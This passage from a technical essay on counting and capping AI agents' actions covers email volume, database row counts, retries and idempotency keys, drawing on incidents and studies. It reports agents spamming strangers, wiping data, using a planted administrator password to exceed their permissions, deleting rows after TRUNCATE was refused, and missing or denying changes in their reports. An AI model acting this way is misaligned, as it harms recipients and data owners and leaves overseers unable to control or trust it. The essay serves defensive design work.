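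Forwarding rules raise the same difficulty. A Gmail user can have up to 40 filters that forward incoming mail automatically, and can forward up to 10,000 messages a day outside the ordinary sending limit. An agent that creates one such filter changes one setting and sends no messages, but the filter may then forward thousands. In Exchange, organisation-wide rules can add up to 100 recipients to a message after the sender submits it, so a gate in front of the agent's `send_email` tool would not count them.

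Calendar invitations are emails too, though an agent usually sends them through a different tool. Exchange allows up to 5,000 recipients on an invitation, five times the maximum for an ordinary message. Microsoft gave one reason for a higher limit in a comment on its 2020 post. An invitation to a list of 2,000 people counts as one recipient, but each person who responds is added to the meeting as an individual attendee, and later changes go to both the list and those individuals. If 1,200 people had responded, moving the meeting would count as 1,201 recipients, so under the ordinary limit the organiser could have sent the invitation but not the update. An agent that creates, moves and then cancels a meeting sends three rounds of mail, even if its log records only three calendar changes.

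Google counts holiday replies towards the user's limit, whereas Microsoft leaves automatic replies out of the tenant's count. Microsoft's exemption suits a fixed notice that someone is away, but extending it to an agent that answers each incoming email would be risky, because the agent writes new text each time and can make new mistakes. The number of its replies also depends on how much mail arrives. If two such agents start answering each other, the exchange may continue indefinitely. SMTP lets servers give automatic delivery notices an empty return address to avoid such loops, but an agent's reply has an ordinary return address. A cap on replies per conversation would end the exchange.

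When an agent replies to all, its mail program copies the recipients from the original message. The agent may supply no addresses, so the gate has to read the finished envelope instead of the tool call. Replying to everyone on entry (b) would produce about 400 deliveries from an action that looks like answering one person. If ten of the staff then replied to everyone, they would add about 4,000 more. These replies don't belong in the agent's count, since other people chose to send them, but they are a good reason to restrict who can write to a large list. Microsoft recommends such restrictions partly to prevent "reply-all storms".

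### Unsolicited mail from the AI Village

The best-documented case of agents sending large amounts of unwanted email comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Its agents have their own computers and email accounts, and work towards goals the organisers set. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes what ten agents did when the organisers asked them to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could between 22 and 26 December 2025.

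The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, mostly thanking software developers and teachers for their work. Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and 12 on the second, while Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and then 31. Claude Sonnet sent 14 to craft bloggers on the second day. The agents recorded 118 acts after three days and 157 by Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether these figures cover all ten agents or only one. An AI model wrote AI Digest's summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general course of events.

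The summary mentions one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, answered "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness. Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, complained angrily in public. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the email to Pike from the experiment's published logs. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It treated the act as complete once its Sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages, although the organisers had asked for confirmation that the recipient appreciated the gesture.

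A limit of 50 emails a day for each agent would have allowed every email in the daily figures above, since the highest figure was 31. A limit of 50 a day for all the agents together would have stopped the last seven of the 57 emails that the three agents sent on the second day. Counting addresses or distinct recipients instead of messages would have given nearly the same totals, because the agents seem to have written to people one at a time. The recipients objected to getting even one email from an AI system they had never contacted.

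The volume was also low in an earlier episode. Willison quotes the organisers' account of two weeks in which four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, or roughly five per agent per day. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody, and a count of deliveries would have been much lower than a count of messages. An operator who counted only deliveries could have missed how often the agents were trying to contact strangers.

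On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. In effect, this is a limit of zero on messages to strangers, with no limit on replies. The organisers put the rule only in the agents' instructions, but a gate could enforce it by checking each address against the mail the agent has received. Willison at first thought they should have disabled the email accounts, but then noted that agents with free use of a web browser could have opened new accounts elsewhere. He also argued that a person should review any message before an agent sends it to a stranger.

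A rule about strangers doesn't help people who already deal with an agent. In 2026 Willison wrote about another experiment, in which an agent ran a café and ordered its supplies. When it made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. The suppliers already dealt with the café, and the daily total of emails may well have been small. A limit on messages per recipient would have restrained the agent, though it would need an exception for corrections that the supplier had to receive.

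## Database changes: statements, rows and knock-on changes

The shop's other limit, 100 modified records a day, is harder to apply than its email limit. A request to send an email usually lists the addresses, but a request to change a database usually only describes the records, and the database finds the ones that match.

Most business databases are relational, meaning that they store data as rows in tables. Programs change the rows by sending *statements* in SQL, the standard language for such databases. The shop's agent might send this one:

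`UPDATE orders SET status = 'delayed' WHERE supplier_id = 7;`

The `WHERE` clause sets a condition, and the database changes every row that meets it. The statement is the same length whether supplier 7 has one order or 50,000, so a gate can't determine from the text how many rows will change.

### Six ways to count one update

The shop's entry (c) was one statement that changed 900 rows. Suppose it was the statement above, and that 100 of supplier 7's 1,000 orders already had the status "delayed". The statement then matched 1,000 rows but changed only 900, and the shop's trigger added a row to the audit table for each changed order.

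Suppose the agent also noticed that customers had cancelled 200 of those 900 orders, and corrected the status of those 200 with a second statement. It sent both statements in one *transaction*, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. The table shows the count under six possible units.

| What the limit counts | First statement alone | Both statements |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1 | 1 |
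| Statements | 1 | 2 |
| Rows matched | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Rows changed | 900 | 1,100 |
| Distinct records changed | 900 | 900 |
| Total row writes, including the audit table | 1,800 | 2,200 |

With a limit of 100 transactions or statements, the agent would have used almost none of its allowance. With a limit of 100 rows, it would have far exceeded the limit under any of the four ways of counting them. The four row counts are within a factor of about two and a half of each other, but they are several hundred times the statement count. An operator should therefore first decide whether to count statements or rows, and can treat the choice between row counts as a refinement.

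Databases differ in which rows they count. PostgreSQL includes matched rows that already had the new value, so it would report 1,000 rows for the first statement. MySQL normally reports only the rows that changed, which would be 900, but a connection setting makes it report matched rows instead. MySQL also has a statement that updates a row if it exists and inserts it otherwise, and MySQL reports two rows for each existing row this statement changes. A gate that relies on reported counts has to account for the database and its settings.

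Counting distinct records lets an agent correct its own mistake without using up more of its allowance. But it misses repeated changes to the same record that add up. If an agent raises one price by 10% five times, it changes one record, and the price ends up 61% higher.

A "record" in the manager's sense may also take up several rows. An order for three products might have one row in a table of orders and three in a table of order items, so 100 such orders would take up 400 rows. If the manager approved a limit of 100 with orders in mind, a gate that counts rows will stop the agent after 25 orders.

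### What the reported count leaves out

The row count a database reports covers only the rows the statement itself changed or matched. It leaves out the 900 rows that the shop's trigger wrote to the audit table. Those rows are harmless, but a trigger can also change stock levels or add rows to a queue from which another program sends emails. If the shop had a trigger that queued a customer email whenever an order's status changed, the agent's first statement would have led to 900 emails, and a gate on the agent's email tool wouldn't have counted any of them.

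Deletions can spread from one table to another. In a relational database, a row can refer to a row in another table, as an order refers to the customer who placed it. The database's designer can set it to block the deletion of a customer who has orders, or to delete the orders too, which is called a *cascade*. Suppose a shop's tables use cascades and a customer has 30 orders with three items each. Deleting the customer removes 121 rows (1 customer, 30 orders and 90 items), but the database reports only one deleted row.

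An operator could try to count these knock-on changes by adding a counting trigger to every table. That works in PostgreSQL, where a cascading deletion fires triggers like any other deletion, but MySQL has traditionally not fired triggers for rows that a cascade removes. It may be easier to set a separate, much lower limit on deleting customers, since the tables' designer knows which deletions cascade.

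Some platforms cap both statements and rows, since a cap on statements alone would allow one enormous update. Salesforce, which makes software for keeping customer records, has long limited the code that customers run on its servers to 150 data-changing statements and 10,000 processed records per transaction. Customers' triggers run in the same transaction and count toward the same limits, so a change that sets off a chain of triggers can reach them. But the counts restart with every transaction, so an agent could change 10,000 records in one transaction and 10,000 more in the next.

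### Commands that report no rows

The SQL command `TRUNCATE` empties a table, and `DROP TABLE` removes the table along with its contents, but neither gives a useful count of the rows removed. After a `TRUNCATE`, PostgreSQL replies with only the name of the command. MySQL usually replies "0 rows affected", which here means that it didn't count the rows. A gate that added up reported rows would record the loss of a million customer rows as zero. The text of the command doesn't show the number of rows either, since it contains only the table's name, much as the request that deleted PocketOS's volume contained only an identifier.

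These commands also differ in whether the operator can undo them. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran a `DROP` inside a transaction on four relational databases and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB didn't, because they make any open transaction permanent before running a `DROP`.

Changing a setting can also delete rows. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials with live agents, an agent shortened how long a table in the ClickHouse database keeps its rows, and ClickHouse immediately deleted the older orders. In another, an agent cut the storage period of a live audit log from seven days to four in Kafka, which stores streams of messages. Kafka discards expired data at a later check, so the deletion would have happened after the agent had finished. A gate that counted rows would have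 recorded nothing in either case.

As with volume deletions, the simplest limit for all of these commands is zero, which the database can enforce through the permissions of the agent's account. PostgreSQL has a separate permission for `TRUNCATE`, so an operator can withhold it and still let the agent delete individual rows. MySQL requires the `DROP` permission for `TRUNCATE`, so withholding that permission blocks both.

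### Why a WHERE clause doesn't bound the number of rows

Since a gate can't determine from a statement how many rows it will change, many safeguards check the statement's form instead. A common rule requires every `UPDATE` and `DELETE` to have a `WHERE` clause. This catches a well-known mistake, in which someone means to change one row but forgets the condition and changes the whole table.

The rule doesn't limit the number of rows, because a condition can match all of them. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0` has a `WHERE` clause and empties the table if the order numbers start at 1. An agent is more likely to write a sensible condition that matches more rows than anyone expected. A request to remove inactive customers might become `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2026-01-01'`, which could match 12 customers or 40,000.

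Kaya and colleagues included a rule of this kind in a denylist, a set of patterns for statements that a gate should block. They tested the denylist on scripted mistakes, without an AI model. It blocked all the mass updates but only half the mass deletions. The result for updates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kaya and colleagues wrote the rule and the test cases in the same week, and the mass updates in the test had no condition. The denylist also failed to block a cleanup of test data that ran on the live data by mistake, because the cleanup used only ordinary, permitted statements.

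A gate that checks each call more thoroughly also can't tell how many rows will change if it checks only the statement. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that gives each tool a contract. The contract has a precondition, which the monitor checks against the call's inputs before the call runs, and a postcondition, which it checks against the result. On 207 test tasks with four models, agents under this framework broke none of the formal rules. An operator could easily write "every `DELETE` has a `WHERE` clause" as a precondition, because the statement is one of the inputs. The number of rows isn't an input, so "at most 100 rows" would have to be a postcondition. If a postcondition fails, the monitor stops the agent, but only after the database has carried out the statement.

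### MySQL's safe-update mode

MySQL has a built-in safeguard, safe-updates mode, that comes closer to a limit on rows. According to the MySQL manual, this mode lets a user modify rows only by giving the key values that identify them, adding a `LIMIT` clause, or both. A key is a column, such as an order number, that MySQL uses to find rows quickly, and `LIMIT 5` stops the statement after five rows.

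The mode differs from a simple ban on statements without a `WHERE` clause. It is stricter in that it rejects a condition that uses no key, and looser in that a statement with a `LIMIT` needs no condition. People easily confuse the two rules. Laursen (2011), in *Bug #59370 safe_update option completely misunderstood in WB*, complained that MySQL Workbench, a desktop program for managing databases, described the mode as forbidding statements without a `WHERE` clause. In a test in *mysql safe-updates_MySQL系统变量sql_safe_updates总结*, a post on the Chinese developer site CSDN, MySQL rejected a statement that would have raised every price in a table by half. It accepted the same statement with `LIMIT 5` added, and changed five rows.

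Safe-updates mode still lets the agent decide how many rows to change. The mode can require a `LIMIT`, but the agent picks the number, so `LIMIT 1000000` passes. A condition such as `id > 0` will usually pass too, because it uses a key. A `LIMIT` is also only a per-action limit, so ten statements with `LIMIT 100` can change 1,000 rows.

An agent that can send any SQL may also be able to turn the mode off. The command-line program turns it on by sending `SET sql_safe_updates=1` when it connects, and a later statement can set the value back to 0. An operator who relies on the mode should have the gate refuse statements that change this setting.

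### A LIMIT on half of the condition

A `LIMIT` of the right size can also fail because it is in the wrong place. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents learn from earlier tasks. In one example, the agent had to delete up to 100 packages from a MySQL table. A package qualified if it either was lost and its entry was last updated before 2023, or weighed less than 5 kilograms.

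The agent first wrote a single `DELETE` in which a *subquery*, a query nested inside the statement, picked out light packages with `LIMIT 100`. MySQL rejected it, because it doesn't support a `LIMIT` in that kind of subquery. The agent then copied the IDs of at most 100 light packages into a temporary table and wrote a `DELETE` with this condition:

*(lost and not updated since before 2023) OR (ID in the temporary table)*

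The `LIMIT` caps only the second branch. Suppose the table has 300 old lost packages and 2,000 light ones. The first branch matches all 300 old lost packages, and the second matches the 100 in the temporary table. If 20 packages match both branches, the statement deletes 380. If there were no old lost packages, it would delete 100, so a test on a small table might not reveal the error.

In MySQL, a developer can fix this by putting the `LIMIT` at the end of the `DELETE`, where it applies to the whole condition. PostgreSQL doesn't accept a `LIMIT` there, so the developer has to use a subquery, which is safe if it contains both branches of the condition. Even a correct `LIMIT` counts rows rather than packages, so if the table had several tracking entries for each package, `LIMIT 100` would cover fewer than 100 packages.

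Zheng and colleagues marked the agent's attempt as a failure for a different reason. They filed it under `agent_validation_failed` because the agent had sent two statements together when the rules allowed one at a time. They describe the query as "logically correct", but it is incorrect for a task with a maximum of 100. If the agent had sent the same two statements one after the other, it would have complied with the rule and kept the faulty condition.

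The agent reported that it had deleted up to 100 packages. It could not have known this from the reply, because the test software returns an empty list after any successful change. If the software returned the number of affected rows, an agent might notice such an error, and a gate could add that number to its tally.

### Rules about the kind of statement

Other safeguards sort statements by type. *AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a database assistant that treats every command that changes data as high-risk. It shows the user a plan and waits for approval, then asks for a second confirmation for commands such as `TRUNCATE` and `DROP`. This is a sensible precaution when a person is at the keyboard, but the type of command is a rough guide to the size of the change. The assistant would ask twice before running `TRUNCATE` on an empty table, but only once before running a `DELETE`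 that removed a million rows. A person who has to approve every one-row update may also stop reading the plans.

A complete ban works well where the agent has no reason to change anything. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested agents that answered questions about a payments database. Agents without a rule against changes submitted 166 statements that would alter the database, across 26 tasks, and corrupted it twice. Agents working under a document that forbade eleven operations, including `DELETE` and `UPDATE`, submitted none, so the software that enforced the rule had nothing to block. The 166 statements and only two corruptions also show that a count of statements is a poor measure of damage. The shop can't use this ban because its agent has to update orders.

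### Damage in nine databases

Kaya and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of the damage that agents do when they send statements to a database. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before the main experiment, which covered nine database systems and six open-weight models in 9,468 trials. In each trial, an agent had up to 15 turns to complete a task in the database of an invented shop. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, for example, the agent was told that the disk was nearly full and that it should free some space immediately.

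The six models were small. Five had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. The loss rates therefore don't predict how often a leading commercial model would make the same mistakes. Kaya and colleagues make a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and their team sells a related product. They disclosed this, did not test their own agent, and published their code and records.

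To detect losses, the researchers designated every fiftieth row in the live data as protected. A trial counted as a loss if a protected row disappeared or changed without the task calling for it, and the database's own recovery features couldn't restore it. The rates are therefore shares of trials, so a trial that lost one protected row counts the same as one that lost a whole table. This method could miss small deletions. In a task about repairing a failing sales report, agents deleted live orders without touching a protected row in 19 of 612 trials.

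The table gives the number of trials with a lasting loss for the four main models, out of 432 for each database and type of account (431 for ClickHouse with default settings). The restricted account had the minimum permissions that the database's makers recommend, except on Kafka, where Kaya and colleagues chose the permissions themselves.

| Database | Any loss, default settings | Loss of original rows, default settings | Loss of original rows, restricted account |
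|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | no user accounts |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 0 |

With default settings, the share of trials with a lasting loss ranged from zero on Cassandra to 15.5% on SQLite. Across models, it ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. But in 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of these came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Valkey had the highest rate of lasting loss of original rows, at 11%.

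Cassandra's figure is zero even though agents destroyed protected rows in 14% of trials there. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it empties or drops a table, and the researchers could restore every loss. Valkey's high figure comes mostly from single commands that empty an entire database, which agents used when they meant to clear test data. The experiment's layout contributed, because it put the live data in the database that Valkey opens by default.

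The restricted account prevented any loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where it lacked the commands that had caused nearly all of the losses. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL and MySQL, because it could still delete and update rows. About half of PostgreSQL's losses of original rows came from an instruction to delete every cancelled order, which the researchers had planted in a customer-support note. An agent can do that with an ordinary `DELETE` that has a `WHERE` clause, so a rule requiring the clause would have allowed it. A limit on the number of rows affected would at least have capped the loss.

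Kaya and colleagues also measured how often agents attempted damage, whether or not they succeeded, by searching each statement for patterns that indicate a deletion or update. The share of trials with an attempt ranged from 36% to 62% across databases, but only from 50% to 56% across the main models. The spread across databases was 4.1 times as wide, which met their preregistered test of whether attempts varied more by database than by model.

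Kaya and colleagues then had to recount because the measure had two faults. It flagged changes that the task had asked for, including in 90% of trials where the task was to delete specified records. It also missed updates in databases that don't use SQL, such as those made with Valkey's `HSET` command. After they included the missed updates on Valkey and OpenSearch, the ratio fell to 2.9. When they used only the hazardous tasks, it was 1.9, with an uncertainty range that included 1, which would mean no difference.

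The first fault wouldn't matter in an operator's gate, because a limit on modified records should count requested changes too. The second would be serious, because a gate that recognises changes by looking for words such as `DELETE` and `UPDATE` will miss any change that uses a different command, and the agent can make those changes without limit.

An agent's own report can't reliably replace the database's count. At least one in five of the damaging trials ended without a report that would have told an operator what had changed. Usually the agent had run out of turns before writing a report, but in at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write, the agent missed or denied the change.

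A count tied to one database account can also miss changes. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts came across it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account didn't allow. Changes made with the password would not have counted toward a limit on the restricted account.

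Refusing a deletion command doesn't always stop an agent from deleting the data another way. In the task about freeing disk space, the restricted accounts on PostgreSQL and MySQL couldn't use `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`. After a refusal, some agents used `DELETE` to remove rows from the same table. This happened in 6 of the 36 PostgreSQL trials and 8 of the 36 MySQL trials, each of which was paired with a trial that used the same model and prompt but default settings. Kaya and colleagues added this analysis after seeing their first results, and the numbers are small. The agents had permission to delete rows and had been asked to free space, so they weren't necessarily trying to evade the restriction.

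An operator who relied only on the ban would have lost rows in those 14 trials. But the switch to `DELETE` helps an operator who counts rows, because PostgreSQL and MySQL both report how many rows a `DELETE` removes. If the gate runs the statement in a transaction, it can also roll back the deletion in either database when the count is over the limit.

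## Retries, failed attempts and duplicates

When PostgreSQL or MySQL rolls back a `DELETE`, the gate has confirmation that no rows were removed. Few of the other systems an agent uses show so clearly whether an action took effect. An email request can return an error even though the email was sent, and the software or the agent will often try again. A limit therefore has to specify how failures and repeats count.

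### Refused, partial and unknown

An agent's request can fail in three ways that affect the count.

The receiving system can *refuse* the request before doing anything, perhaps because the address is malformed or the sender is over a rate limit. A refused request has no effect on anyone outside, though the agent may still have used a model call to produce it.

A request can also fail partway. If the shop's agent sends one message to ten customers, the mail server may accept eight addresses and reject two. Repeating the whole request would then send the eight customers a second copy. A tool that issues a refund and then emails the customer may fail after the refund, and repeating that request would refund the customer twice.

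Finally, a request can *time out*, which leaves its effect unknown. The request may have been lost on the way, it may still be in a queue, or it may have succeeded and only the answer was lost. The sender can't tell these cases apart, and an error code doesn't always help. Error 429 (too many requests) normally means the request was refused, but error 504 means an intermediate server got no answer in time, so the action may or may not have happened.

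### How one email becomes two

In entry (d) of the shop's log, a customer received two copies of a message after a timeout and two retries. This could have happened as follows:

1. The agent calls `send_email`, and the software passes the message to the mail provider.
2. The provider accepts the message, delivers it and sends back a confirmation.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives. After 30 seconds the software records a timeout.
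4. The software tries again. This request never reaches the provider, so it times out too.
5. The software tries a third time. The provider can't tell that the message is a repeat, so it delivers a second copy, and this time the confirmation arrives.

The agent made one tool call to send one email. The software made three attempts and detected one success, but the customer received two copies.

Under Klensin's SMTP standard, the sending program should wait ten minutes for the final confirmation, because giving up sooner would typically lead to several copies of the message. Software that waits only 30 seconds is much more likely to send duplicates.

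Retries can also multiply. If the agent makes a failing call up to three times, and the software tries each of those calls three times, the provider may receive nine requests. A gate between the agent and the software would count three calls. To count every attempt, the operator has to place the counter after the last piece of software that retries.

### Ten requests under three rules

A limit can count attempts, confirmed successes or distinct intended actions. An *intended action* is one thing the user wants done, however many requests it takes. Suppose the shop asks its agent to tell five customers that their orders are late. The table shows the running count under each rule and the number of messages customers receive, including duplicates.

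| Request | Result | Attempts | Confirmed successes | Intended actions | Copies delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana | accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Ben | refused, malformed address | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Ben, corrected | accepted | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Carla | timed out, but delivered | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Carla, retry | timed out, never arrived | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6. Carla, retry | accepted | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
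| 7. Dan | refused, over the rate limit | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8. Dan, retry | accepted | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9. Ana, same notice by mistake | accepted | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 10. Eva | accepted | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

With a limit of five, the counting rule determines who hears from the shop. If the limit counts attempts, the agent must stop after request 5, and Dan and Eva hear nothing. If it counts confirmed successes, the agent must stop after request 9, so Eva hears nothing, although Ana and Carla have each had two copies. If it counts intended actions, the agent can make all ten requests.

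Counting attempts suits a limit on load or cost, because every request uses some capacity even if it fails. It is a poor measure of what customers experience, because failed attempts during a morning of network trouble could use up the day's allowance before anyone receives an email.

Counting confirmed successes comes closer to measuring the effect on other people, but here it gives six when customers received seven copies, because it misses the first copy to Carla. An operator who wants a firm ceiling can count each timeout as a success until there is evidence otherwise. That would give eight, which is one too many but safer than an undercount.

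Counting intended actions matches what the user asked for and doesn't penalise the agent for the provider's faults. But the gate has to block repeats of any action that has already succeeded. Otherwise, if request 9 isn't counted because Ana's notice already has been, the agent could send Ana the same notice a thousand times. The gate also needs its own rule for recognising repeats, such as one delay notice per order, because an agent that could label its own requests as retries could avoid the limit.

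### The runaway accounting agent

A limit that counts only successes doesn't cap cost. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. The article attributes the case, which involved no attacker, to the latest AI Risk and Resilience report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy.

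In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) gives a cause, which he also attributes to the Google Cloud and Mandiant report. He writes that the agent was reconciling a ledger for a financial-services company when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. Help Net Security doesn't mention the empty value or the failed tool, so these details are less certain than the number of calls and the cost.

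If Churchill is right, a limit of 100 corrected records might never have stopped the agent, because it never managed to correct the record it was stuck on. A limit on successful API calls might have worked better. The company had to pay for the calls, so many of them presumably returned an answer, even though the correction kept failing. A rule that counts successes therefore has to define what a success is.

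A limit on attempts would have worked in either case. The calls averaged about $3.33 each, so a limit of 300 would have kept the bill to about $1,000. At its average rate, the agent would have reached that limit in just over a minute.

Churchill argues that the check has to come before each paid call, because a warning based on the bill would have arrived too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that cloud billing alerts run about a day behind spending. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and alert a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. An operator can enforce this with a second, much lower limit on consecutive failures, such as five failed attempts at the same record.

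### What research systems charge for

Developers of recent research systems have chosen different conventions, mostly to suit what they wanted to conserve.

HarnessPro counts even refused calls. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026, *Harness Pro*) designed it to reduce cost as well as improve results. In one configuration, after 14 tool calls the software reminds the agent to avoid redundant checks, after 26 it tells the agent to concentrate on finishing and verifying the task, and after 44 it blocks further calls.

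Such a budget can also reduce the quality of the work. When Pan and colleagues added only the reminders to an earlier method, the average cost of a programming task fell from $2.68 to $1.75, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 75%. An agent that has to save calls may skip some that would have helped.

In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction*, only completed submissions count toward the agent's limit. This makes sense because the resource-intensive step is running the prediction program, which produces 25 structures for each submission, and invalid submissions never reach that step.

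May and colleagues used both conventions in one experiment. Failed replies from the model counted towards the agent's limit of 40 turns. Each task also capped how much hidden information the agent could reveal, and calls refused at that cap didn't count towards it because they revealed nothing. Under the tight cap, an agent whose variables persisted between turns, as in its training, averaged 13.2 attempted turns but only 9.8 logged steps. An operator who looked only at logged steps would undercount the turns used by about a quarter.

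*SkillHorizon* falls in between. It doesn't count retries of a failed connection, so the shop's ten requests would count as eight once the two retries to Carla are left out.

### "Once per order"

The same ambiguity arises even when the limit is one. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for AI agents, the written policy for an online shop states that the tools for modifying an order "can only be called once per order". Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, points out that the policy doesn't specify whether "once" means one attempt or one success. This matters if an agent calls one of these tools with the wrong item number and gets an error. An agent that reads "once" as one attempt would have to tell the customer that the order can no longer be changed, while an agent that reads it as one success would correct the number and try again.

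Cao audited 1,368 runs across 114 retail tasks and found none that the ambiguity affected. The tools accept changes only to orders whose status is "pending", and a successful change moves the order to a different status, so a second change is rejected. A failed call presumably leaves the order pending, so the agent can retry any number of times until a change succeeds, however the policy is read.

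A status check of this kind would also prevent duplicates after a timeout. If the shop's system had changed the order but the confirmation got lost, the check would reject a retry because the order was no longer pending. The agent would then see an error even though the original request had worked, so it should look up the order before telling the customer that the change failed.

This approach depends on having a status to check. Cao notes that a single status governs each retail procedure, which makes the rule easy to build into the tools. In the airline part of τ²-bench, which has more complex rules and tools that enforce fewer of them, ambiguities in the policy did affect the results.

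### Idempotency keys

An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "delayed" is idempotent, but charging a card or sending an email isn't. Under the standard for HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, programs should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless they can confirm that repeating it is harmless or that the original never took effect. An *idempotency key* is a label that makes such a request safe to repeat.

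Stripe, a payments company, describes a typical version in its API documentation. The client generates a random label of up to 255 characters and sends it with the request in a field called `Idempotency-Key`. Stripe carries out the request and stores the key with its reply. If the same request arrives again with the same key, Stripe sends back the stored reply and doesn't charge the card again. If a request reuses the key with different details, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error.

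Stripe stores its reply to a request even when the reply is a server error, so retrying with the same key returns the same error. If Stripe rejects the request's values before starting work, it doesn't store the reply, so the client can correct the values and try again.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with that key as new. If an agent's payment times out on Friday and the agent waits until Monday for a person to approve a retry, the retry could charge the customer a second time, even with the original key.

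The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common format for these keys. Its draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, uses the same field name as Stripe. Under the draft, each service sets its own expiry time and should publish it. The draft also suggests separate errors for a missing key, a key reused with different content, and a repeat that arrives while the server is still handling the original. The October 2025 version was still a draft, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Developers therefore have to check how each service handles keys.

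A key prevents a duplicate only if the repeated request carries the same key. Software that retries automatically can easily reuse the key. But if the software reports the timeout to the agent, the agent may respond with a new tool call, and code that generates a new key for every call would make the retry look like a new payment. A key computed from the text of an email may also change, because the model may word the email differently the second time.

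It is safer for the gate to build the key from the task, for instance `delay-notice:order-4417`. The same key can then define the intended action for the count. In the table of ten requests, request 9 would have had the same key as request 1, so the gate could have refused request 9.

### Systems without keys

Ordinary email has no idempotency key. A message normally carries a Message-ID, and some mail systems discard a second copy with the same ID, but the SMTP standard doesn't require this. A tool that rebuilds the message will usually give it a new ID anyway.

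The Gmail API's method for sending messages doesn't accept a key, and neither does Microsoft Graph's. Graph does accept a `transactionId` for calendar events, which lets the server recognise a repeated request to create the same event. Some commercial email services, such as Resend, accept a key for messages. The key stops the service from accepting the same request twice, but it can't prevent duplicates that arise when the service passes the message to the recipient's mail server.

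An operator can also reduce the risk by having the software save a Gmail message as a draft and then send the draft. Gmail deletes a draft when it sends it, so a second request to send the same draft should fail, much as a second change to a τ²-bench order does. The software can also check the Sent folder after a timeout and retry only if the message isn't there, though a queued message might not have appeared yet. In a database, a column that must contain a unique request number works like a key, because the database rejects a second row with the same number.

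Where none of these methods is available, the operator has to choose between the risk of a duplicate and the risk that the message never arrives. The software should retry an urgent product recall notice, because a second copy does little harm and a missing one could do a great deal. It is better not to retry a marketing email.

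## Keeping the count: estimates, reservations and records

A gate that counts an email only after it has gone out can't stop the email that breaks the limit. Before an action runs, the gate needs an estimate of how many units the action will use. It also needs a tally that stays correct when other actions are still in progress or have timed out.

### Estimating the size of an action

For an ordinary message, the gate can count the addresses in the tool call or, if the mail program adds some, on the finished envelope. For a mailing list, it can look up the members in the organisation's directory. For a database change, it can first run a trial query with the same condition. Before the shop's agent updates supplier 7's orders, for example, the gate could run:

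`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE supplier_id = 7;`

These estimates can be out of date by the time the action runs. Someone may add 50 people to the mailing list after the lookup. Another program may add orders for supplier 7 after the trial query, so a gate that counted 95 rows under a limit of 100 might let through an update that changes 105. The trial query also leaves out any rows that triggers or cascades change.

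In PostgreSQL and MySQL, the `EXPLAIN` command can estimate a row count without running the query. The estimate is quick, but it relies on stored statistics about the table and can be far too low, so an operator shouldn't use it to enforce a limit.

To keep a database update from exceeding its estimate, the gate can have the trial query return the matching order numbers and then restrict the update to those orders. New orders for supplier 7 wouldn't be on the list, so the update could change fewer orders than estimated but not more.

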